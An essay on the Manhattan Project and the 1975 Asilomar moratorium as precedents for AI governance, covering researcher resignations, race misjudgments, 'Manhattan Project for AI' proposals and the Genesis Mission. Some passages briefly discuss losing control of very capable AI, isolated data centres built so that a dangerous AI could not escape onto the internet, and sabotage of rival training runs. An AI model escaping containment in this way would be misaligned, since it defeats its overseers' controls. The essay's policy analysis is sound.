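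Historians differ about Szilard. In the Nuclear Museum's *William Lanouette's Interview*, his biographer attributes his obscurity partly to his being too far ahead of his time. Wellerstein is less generous. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace in April 2014 that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary", and that physicists had good reason to ignore him in 1934, when nobody knew of any nuclear process that would do what his patent required. This is uncomfortable for people who warn early about AI, because their contemporaries may be unable to tell whether they are visionaries or cranks until it is nearly too late.

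Wellerstein nonetheless considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it began a system of secrecy. Individual physicists censored themselves, then journals screened papers, then civilian officials took over, and by 1943 the Army was in charge. The physicists who started this expected it to be temporary, but by 1945 the Army was using secrecy against Szilard.

### Meitner and Rotblat

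Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, came from a Jewish family and had fled Germany in 1938. In 1943, when she was working in Stockholm, the British invited her to join their team at Los Alamos. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Her nephew Otto Frisch did go. Cooper cites her against Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. One refusal is enough to show that scientists don't always go ahead, but her absence had no visible effect on the project.

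Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, and he left in December. Writers usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. Cooper quotes his later explanation that people stay because the work "becomes an addiction" and they find a justification for it afterwards.

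Hardly anyone at Los Alamos knew why Rotblat had left. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that the authorities silenced Rotblat with a threat of deportation. In Rotblat's own, milder account, his superiors asked him not to discuss his reasons, and colleagues heard he was worried about his wife in Poland. Either way, his example couldn't influence his colleagues, who were best placed to follow it.

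Rotblat's influence came later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which gave Western and Soviet scientists a private place to discuss arms control, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. An AI researcher who wants to imitate him should probably study the fifty years of organising that followed his resignation as closely as the resignation itself.

### The Franck Report and the petition

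By the spring of 1945 the project's Chicago laboratory had done most of its work on the bomb, and its scientists had time to think about what would follow. Szilard had arranged to reach Roosevelt through Eleanor Roosevelt, but the president died on 12 April. In late May Szilard met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said the bomb had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what the money had bought.

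In June a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, wrote a report to the government. According to the Nuclear Museum, Eugene Rabinowitch drafted most of it, and the seven scientists who signed included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who had helped to discover plutonium. They argued that America could not keep its atomic monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make other countries less willing to trust an American proposal for international control. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first.

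Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the deaths a longer war would cause. Within a week Oppenheimer's panel had advised against a demonstration.

Szilard then drafted a petition opposing any use of the bomb on Japan. The final version was milder, as the Nuclear Museum notes, and asked America not to launch an atomic attack until it had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it on 17 July 1945, the day after the first test.

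The petition never reached Truman. Ord blames Byrnes, but the Army's correspondence shows that it went from Compton to General Groves's office, which held it until 1 August, a week after the order to drop the bomb had gone out. After the war the Army refused to let Szilard publish the text.

The signatories made up about 1 percent of the project's scientists, based on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 worked on it. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, the most popular option, chosen by 46 percent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough to cover what happened at Hiroshima.

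### Civilian control, 1945 and 1946

The scientists did win a fight after the war, against the May–Johnson bill. The bill, which the War Department backed in October 1945, would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Its supporters hoped to pass it quickly. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, joined them into a national federation, and sent members to Washington to explain nuclear physics to congressmen and reporters. Szilard was one of the first to lobby against it. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had initially supported it.

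The May-Johnson bill stalled, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative that put civilians in charge. Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

Since the petition, the bomb had become public knowledge, newspapers wanted to hear from the people who had built it, and Congress was considering a specific bill that could be defeated. The scientists also had allies in McMahon and eventually Truman, who preferred civilian control. Zia Mian, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear disarmament, similarly looks for lessons in the initiatives Szilard helped organise.

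The scientists changed who controlled the weapons, but they did not slow the arms race that Franck's committee had feared. The civilian commission created by the 1946 act went on to build thousands of bombs. The act also kept strict secrecy, allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches, and cut off the exchange of nuclear information even with Britain.

### Racing a German bomb that never came

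Most of these scientists had joined the project, or helped to start it, because they thought they were racing Hitler. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield argues that they were wrong, and that people who worry about AI could make the same mistake.

The information available to the scientists changed over time. In 1939 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had started a secret project. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. They couldn't tell whether anyone in Germany had made the same calculation, and they urged Britain to start production, if only to deter a German attack.

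In the first half of 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build a bomb, but the Allies didn't find out for more than two years. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German project, since it was their justification for their own. By late 1944 investigators following the troops into Europe had established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued after that finding and after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

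Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. If nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin died in 1953, international control might have had a better chance. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

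Belfield's other case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and analysts at RAND, including Ellsberg, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to survive an attack. Ellsberg didn't join RAND's pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield had heard people in AI safety give Ellsberg's reason for not taking a pension.

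The worry is that such people will one day become convinced of an "AGI gap" and might then back an American sprint against a Chinese project that doesn't exist, which would speed up the technology they fear. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Belfield advises these people to make sure they are really in a race, to be careful when someone insists on secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

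One reader objected that this is hindsight, and that the scientists were right to proceed when Hitler might win. Belfield, who had already written that they were "arguably right" given what they knew, largely agrees, but replies that strikingly little changed once they knew more. I think this is the stronger version of the argument, because it is hard to blame anyone for starting in 1941 but much easier to ask why only Rotblat left in 1944.

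Ord goes further and calls the German bomb a serious threat even with hindsight. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than America spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial capacity. In April 1942 its physicists ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany mainly lacked exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven out. The Allies could not have counted on that shortage to prevent a German bomb.

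The estimate of a decade is also doubtful. It assumes that the scientists' advocacy was decisive, and people usually have the Einstein letter in mind. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, for example, credits the letter with launching the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter produced only a small committee, and that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without it. The main push came from Britain in 1941. When the American committee's chairman filed away the British scientists' report, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and persuaded more influential Americans to act. This weakens Belfield's argument less than it might seem, because Frisch and Peierls, who began the British effort, also feared a German bomb.

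A delay might not have helped anyway. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, but probably to several countries at once. Two mistaken races also don't show that such mistakes are typical. American analysts made the opposite mistake too, expecting the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. Belfield accepts this and offers the two cases only as a caution.

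The warning applies only partly to AI. Frontier labs sell their models, so anyone can see that they are competing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has begun a secret sprint. To detect one, Belfield suggests tracking computing power, public spending and researchers who stop publishing, the sign that alerted the Soviets to the American work in 1940.

A bigger difference is that beating Hitler to the bomb would have removed the danger of a German monopoly, but winning the AI race doesn't remove the danger if nobody can control a very capable AI. The physicists faced one risk of this kind in 1942, when Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. The team did the calculations and satisfied itself that this would not happen. Ord praises the team for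 checking but notes that secrecy ruled out external review, and that in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb by a factor of three.

### AI researchers who leave, and those who stay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained Anthropic's new models, resigned very publicly from the company in September 2026. Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, reports that he had left OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety, and that Anthropic disappointed him. In this he resembles Rotblat, who also left when his reason for taking part turned out to be false. Cooper's examples are less similar. Ed Newton-Rex, who led the music generation team at Stability AI, resigned in 2023 because the company insisted on training models on copyrighted data without paying for it. That is a reasonable thing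 to resign over, but it has little to do with the atomic scientists' objections.

Coxon's departure had more immediate effect than Rotblat's. News of it led the Wall Street Journal's homepage, and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Its other effects are less clear. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, but he had been issuing warnings before Coxon left.

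Thompson asks why people build something they think could destroy the world. In November, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) looked for an answer in Rhodes's history of the bomb in *Why would anyone build it?*. Most of the physicists he found there, who include Szilard and Frisch, kept working. Some thought the discovery was inevitable, and some thought the enemy would make it first. James Chadwick, who later led the British team, realised in 1941 that someone would build the bomb, and took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years. Tallarita adds that states want such weapons as marks of power, and that people who accept a catastrophe in theory often can't believe in it. He includes himself, because he has worried about AI since 2015 without changing his life.

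He concludes that superintelligent AI, if it is feasible, will very probably be built for some of the same reasons. His account of the motives is persuasive, but his case for inevitability is weaker. Ord counts five major powers that attempted a bomb during the war. Only the Americans, with British help, succeeded, so a bomb in 1945 was not inevitable, though one may have been eventually.

The Common Dreams essay of 4 December 2026 draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and agency. Good evidence supports this, but much of it concerns people who sped up the bomb. Ord thinks individuals, including Oliphant, Lawrence and Groves, may have shifted the date by a year or more. He credits the scientists who tried to steer events with great foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall". Wellerstein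 would give more weight to institutions than to any individual, but he makes an exception for Vannevar Bush, who turned a small research effort into a production programme.

I suspect there is a reason for this imbalance. Oliphant needed to convince a few powerful people, whereas Szilard needed every laboratory that could measure neutrons to keep quiet, and one refusal in Paris defeated him. An AI researcher who resigns is in Szilard's position if other people can do the same work. Even in Cooper's best example, in which Google employees including Meredith Whittaker pressed the company in 2018 to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google did so and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

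The open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development, avoids some of these problems. It is public and asks for a policy that would bind every company, so it resembles the lobbying of 1945 and 1946 more than it resembles Szilard's petition. But the atomic scientists had a specific bill to defeat and soon another to support.

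## Calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI"

The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted the US government to help slow AI development. Other people want the government to fund AI on a vast scale or take charge of it, and they often call this "a Manhattan Project for AI". The name is used for two different proposals. One is for the state to try to reach AGI before its rivals do, and the other is for it to gather researchers and companies to make AI safe.

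The phrase predates the current AI boom. In an essay from about 2019, *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina complained that such calls were already common. They quoted Ron Brachman, who had run a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brachman thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to "create an AI system that has the competence of a three-year old". Within about five years, people were proposing a project to build an AI that could outperform any adult.

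### A race to AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the idea an official proposal. The first key recommendation in its *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Commission suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give supplies for AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

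The Commission's proposal is much less like the wartime project than its name suggests. The Army ran the bomb project, owned the plants and limited what scientists could tell each other. The Commission would leave the work with the companies, pay them and give them priority. Its recommendation included no budget or safety conditions. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Alexander Karp at Palantir, so the charge of commercial interest applies here too, although it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

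The goal was also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Matching ordinary people is a different goal from outperforming the best of them at everything, and losing control of an AI that could do the second would be far more dangerous.

A race to AGI also requires a rival pursuing it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that the United States led in most of the AI-related categories it compared, although China was advancing rapidly. That is evidence of competition but not of a Chinese sprint to AGI, and Haydn Belfield had warned two years earlier against confusing the two. In the Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the item on competition in advanced technology refers readers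 to a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether the Commission repeated its call for a Manhattan Project. The Commission did explain its reasoning about quantum computers that could break today's encryption. It "presumes that China is actively racing" to build them and is probably hiding its best work. This presumption may be prudent, but the physicists who feared a German bomb also presumed the worst about their rival.

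Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, adopted the comparison in February 2025 while touring the national laboratories. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* quotes him saying that it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI". Later that week at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium, he said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," according to WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. He called it critical that America win "just like Manhattan Project 1". However, Germany wasn't trying to build a bomb on any serious scale for most of the original project.

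The event at Oak Ridge was more modest. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) reports that more than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying out commercial AI models on research problems. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, issued a statement alongside Wright's. Wright also announced plans to develop nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI.

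### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* begins by saying that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. It also calls the mission comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

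Trump ordered the energy secretary to create an "American Science and Security Platform", which would join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models that could help run experiments. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the mission's six priority fields as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. AI is meant to speed up science in all of these fields, and Trump did not order anyone to build AGI.

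A president can't create money by executive order, and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Genesis Mission's full vision would depend on Congress, other agencies and private partners. In July 2026 the mission had a headline budget of $5 billion, with several agencies contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). By October it had chosen 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Despite the announcement's title, the awards are for using AI in research. Twelve projects in that month's round had reached the second phase of funding and shared $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), or about $13 million each.

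The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today. The full $5 billion for the Genesis Mission is about 4 percent of that. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, had spent months asking Congress for more. He also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research, a dispute covered in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). General Groves did not face these problems with the Manhattan Project because most members of Congress voted for its budget without knowing what it was for.

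The Commission proposed that the United States race to AGI. Genesis, the funded programme, invokes the Manhattan Project but has a different aim. Critics who treat Genesis as a crash programme for AGI are objecting more to the speeches about it than to what it funds.

### A project to make AI safe

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, had used the name for a different purpose in May 2023. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, written for Politico Magazine, he argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control, and that the government should bring those companies together.

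Under his plan, the heads of the leading labs would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on shared safety rules. The government would build highly secure data centres, cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous AI could not escape onto the internet. Companies would have to cooperate on safety research and train and test risky models inside these centres. Academics would get access to large models to study how they work, and government agencies would get a place to train their own models.

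Hammond's proposal is closer in form to the real Manhattan Project than anything the Commission proposed, because he wanted government sites, physical isolation and the power to compel. But his aim of improving safety has almost no precedent in the wartime programme, where safety was a check on the work and never the reason for it. The scientists who calculated whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere were on the team designing it, and secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their results. Hammond's plan to give academics access would partly fix this lack of outside review.

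The history also suggests that a project's original purpose may not last. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler, and the work continued after that reason had gone. A government that had gathered the best AI researchers and models in one secure place for safety could similarly order them to race instead. A safety project would need some protection against this, such as a law that limits its purpose or foreign partners who can object.

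One later proposal, made by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in October 2023, does include foreign partners. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This resembles the international authority that Oppenheimer helped to design in 1946 much more than it resembles the Manhattan Project, and it would face the same problem of getting the leading powers to agree.

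Governments have started smaller projects, such as the AI taskforce that Britain set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Its job was to test models that companies had built, so it gave the state expertise but not the control Hammond had in mind.

Some people would combine the two projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running an AGI project, and that a comfortable lead over China would give it time to work on safety. This is probably the best argument for racing that a person worried about AI can make. But the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a discouraging precedent. In the four years it lasted, the United States failed to reach an agreement on international control and kept building bombs. Even with a lead, a country's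 leaders would have to choose to spend time on safety while their rival was catching up.

### Five differences, revisited

Before any of these proposals were made, Martin, a historian of physics, and Halina, a philosopher of science, listed five ways in which AI was unlike the Manhattan Project. Some of these differences have since held up much better than others.

They argued first that physicists had done the hard scientific work before 1942, so the money could go into engineering, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. This makes the physics sound more settled than it was. When the Army took over, physicists had known about fission for less than four years and nobody had sustained a chain reaction. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple bomb it had planned, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a harder design.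 Still, physicists in 1942 had theoretical grounds for thinking a bomb would probably work.

The point has become much weaker as an objection to racing. There is still no accepted theory of intelligence, but companies have built very capable AI without one, largely by training bigger models with more data and computing power. A government therefore knows roughly what to buy if it wants more capable AI, but not if it wants safe AI, because nobody has an equally dependable method for making a very capable system do what people intend. Martin and Halina's objection now applies mainly to Hammond's project, which they can't have had in mind.

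Martin and Halina also argued that the bomb was a well-defined problem. After the test in the New Mexico desert, everyone on the project knew it had succeeded, but researchers couldn't agree on how to recognise AGI. This argument has held up well, and the Commission's double definition illustrates the problem. They allowed that narrower AI has clearer goals, but said it would involve many separate projects, each of which must be judged individually. The Genesis Mission, with its 297 awards, looks like such a collection of projects.

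Their third difference was the concentration of talent. Physicists who fled Europe in the 1930s had joined a strong young generation of Americans, and nearly all of them worked toward one goal during the war. AI experts worked for competing companies, and Martin and Halina doubted that a modern state had the "clout" to gather them. Frontier AI has become so expensive that a handful of companies do most of it, which would make a government takeover easier. But the government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 over military uses of its models shows that a company can resist the government even while supplying it.

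The argument about money has held up worst. Martin and Halina put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in prices at the time they wrote, and found no AI project that came close. They thought the world might spend that much on AI over several decades. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calls the current build-out of data centres larger than the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing combined, and expects four American companies to spend three times the cost of the Marshall Plan on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. The objection still holds in that no one directs this money, which the companies are spending to beat each other.

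Finally, Martin and Halina argued that fear of Hitler gave the wartime project an urgency that AI lacked. "Whatever our concerns about AI, they don't quite reach that scale," they wrote. Many people would now disagree. Wright fears that China will win, which is a reason to speed up. Researchers who think AI could kill everyone fear that someone will win before the technology is safe, which is usually a reason to slow down. In 1942 most of the fear was of Hitler, and it gave nearly everyone a reason to speed up.

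Martin and Halina accepted only one resemblance, which was political. The Manhattan Project made a weapon but had little success in managing it, because the people who understood the technology had little say over its use. AI companies are in a stronger position than the Chicago scientists were, since they own the models and can set terms in a contract, but their individual employees are not. Martin and Halina also noted that many people who made the comparison did so "without the military implications in mind". By 2025 that was no longer true of Wright, the leading American advocate, who spoke at a weapons laboratory and put defence first among the things AI would change.

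They preferred to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Chakravorti (2026) argues in Foreign Policy that AI should instead be compared to nuclear weapons, because it brings similar systemic risks and a similar need for coordination. *AI and the A-bomb*, a 2024 article by Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, takes a position between these and discusses where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails. Both technologies have military and civilian uses and have become objects of rivalry between great powers. But AI is a general-purpose technology that companies lead, and software spreads far more easily than enriched uranium. A government could perhaps repeat the rapid development of 1942 to 1945, but it would find it much harder to keep the result to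 itself.

### A public project and a private industry

Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, objects to the comparison because it is comforting. In *Against historic normalization*, an issue of his newsletter Chartbook, Tooze (2026) argues that people who are uncertain about the present tend to choose historical parallels with tolerable endings. They talk about the Manhattan Project and "less of Hiroshima, Nagasaki". The familiar story ends in victory over fascism, so anyone who applies it to AI implies that AI will turn out all right too.

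Tooze also objects to who is in charge. In a Financial Times column published the same week, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy that opened an age of government-funded science. AI, by contrast, came out of private companies and the technology behind search engines and advertising. The companies first paid for it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street. Tooze cites a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about existential risk, people suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their position.

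This last point is his most useful, because it identifies a pressure to continue that the wartime project did not have. A president could have ended the bomb programme by ending its budget, but a president who wanted to stop AI development today would also face pressure from investors, pension funds and lenders. Tooze draws the contrast a little too sharply when he writes of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". Large companies built and ran much of the Manhattan Project. DuPont, for example, ran the Hanford reactors for a fee of one dollar. His main distinction still holds, because the government owned the plants and was the only customer.

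Tooze's claim about comfort is less general than he suggests. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a 2025 reply to an Energy Department post on social media, treats the wartime project as a warning about secrecy and nationalism. It notes that Daniel Ellsberg wanted a different Manhattan Project, one to dismantle the nuclear arsenals. The essay is not reassuring. But Tooze is right about the officials who promise to win, because they usually end the story in August 1945, before the arms race.

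The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is more concerned with how the comparison helps companies at home. It argues that if AI is a national race, limiting corporate power seems unpatriotic, like blocking Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Companies therefore have a reason to like the comparison even when the government isn't paying them. The institute's argument is also a fair criticism of the Commission's recommendation, which would have given AI companies public money and first call on supplies and asked only for speed in return.

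Gibbons connects command, safety and the project framing, three aspects of the nuclear analogy that she thinks people have neglected. She worries about one person controlling releases, and a state-run project would not by itself end that control, because it could transfer the decision from a company executive to the president. She notes that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. A government that took over AI development could adopt such a rule from the start.

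Nuclear weapons and AI models pose different safety problems because they cause harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon does damage when someone detonates it, and the state that owns it tries to keep it locked up until then. Companies release AI models to the public, and Gibbons points out that the harm comes later, when people use them maliciously. Guards and fences worked tolerably well for bombs, but they protect a model only until it is released. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. That conclusion counts against a crash programme, whose purpose is to save time.

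### How rivals would respond

These critics all look at the project mainly from the American side. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider how China would respond to it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which supplied training data. None of the three opposes American leadership in AI.

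*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could use the AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, which might kill everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to act early, first by spying, then with cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A Manhattan Project for AI would be an especially tempting target, because a huge computing site in the desert is hard to hide and its purpose would be obvious. The paper would rather the United States deter other countries from trying to build superintelligence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete by making its own chips and putting AI to use.

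The history of the bomb gives this argument mixed support. The Allies did sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water, but they were already at war. Stalin responded to the Manhattan Project by spying on it and building his own bomb. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate in kind. An American crash programme therefore seems more likely to provoke a Chinese one than an attack.

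Sabotage is also harder to time against AI than against a reactor. A rival would have to judge when a project was near superintelligence, though researchers don't agree on how to tell, and the work might be spread over many sites. China can already see American companies building enormous data centres. A government project would change what China thinks they are for. Companies can say they are selling a product, but a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI would leave much less doubt about its purpose.

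### What defenders mean by the name

Defenders of the phrase can answer most of this by saying that they use "Manhattan Project" loosely, to mean only urgency, money and coordination, and that nobody is proposing secret cities or a weapon. The wording of official statements partly supports them. Trump's order compares the urgency and ambition of the two efforts, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* presents Wright's remark as a comparison of urgency. Wright later said that Genesis would call on the country's best minds and industries as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had, according to AIP. He also made his best-known remarks at two laboratories that the Manhattan Project had founded, where the comparison was a compliment to the staff.

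This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that AI isn't a bomb, but it is less convincing if one examines the three items. American officials do express urgency, but public funding is a small fraction of what the name implies, and private funding, though enormous, is uncoordinated. American AI most clearly lacks the Manhattan Project's coordination, which Hammond's plan would have supplied and the Commission's would not.

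An official who only wants to call for urgency, money and coordination could cite Apollo just as well. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), released with the order, names Apollo as the inspiration and describes a peaceful effort to speed up discovery. Apollo was also a race against a rival power, and it cost more than the bomb, but NASA did most of it in public and the Soviet Union had no reason to fear a Moon landing. Invoking the Manhattan Project adds the suggestion that the winner will hold a decisive weapon, and foreign governments will hear that whether or not the speaker intends it.

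## What the 1975 Asilomar conference decided and left out

For people who want AI developers to slow down, Asilomar is a more encouraging precedent than the Manhattan Project. In the usual account, biologists in the 1970s saw a danger in their own work, stopped it, met at Asilomar to write safety rules, and resumed without harming anyone. Much of this is true, but the biologists stopped only some of their experiments and discussed only some of the questions those experiments raised. City councillors, activists and senators took up the other questions.

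### A tumour virus in gut bacteria

In 1971, Paul Berg called off a project by his graduate student Janet Mertz. She planned to copy genes of the monkey virus SV40 inside *E. coli* and return them to mammalian cells, to learn how the virus causes tumours. That June, while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, she described the plan to her classmates and to Robert Pollack, who ran the course. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria could escape, live in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene.

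Mertz shared Pollack's worry about an accident, but she also worried about what would happen if the work succeeded. Yi, citing a 1977 interview with Mertz, traces this to a class at MIT in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed how genetic engineering might serve eugenics and war. Mertz dropped the project. In 1972, after finding the easier way to join DNA, she destroyed the SV40 molecules she had made instead of putting them into bacteria, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene. She later said that the value of a discovery was for society to judge, not "for us, as scientists".

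In January 1973 Berg and others brought nearly 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale argued that people trying to control cancer should accept some risk, and that even five or ten deaths might be few compared with the lives they would save. Berg thought that scientists who made no serious effort to define the hazards would be playing Russian roulette, partly with the health of people who depended on their judgment. He had his own laboratory staff take blood tests. All of them had antibodies to SV40, so they had all been exposed to the virus, although nobody had fallen ill.

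That June, Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about the simpler technique he had developed with Stanley Cohen. Worried participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made their letter public. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had joined Boyer and Cohen in copying frog DNA inside bacteria, without telling Berg. Other scientists soon wanted the materials. According to *DOOMSDAY*, a Time report from the period, some of these scientists were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

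### Two types of experiment to defer

The Academy chose Berg to lead a committee, which met at MIT in April 1974. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July and asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson were among the eleven people who signed it.

One type of experiment involved plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to each other. Scientists should not build plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked, or plasmids that combine resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature. The other type joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself.

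The signatories asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Morrow's frog experiment did. The moratorium was therefore narrower than many later accounts suggest. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), for example, describes scientists in 1974 as halting their research, as if the whole field had stopped. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the committee kept its list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

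The signatories also asked the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting in early 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since there were few experimental data. Anyone who wants precautions against AI before a disaster can cite that admission, though the biologists were worried about experiments that laboratories could already do.

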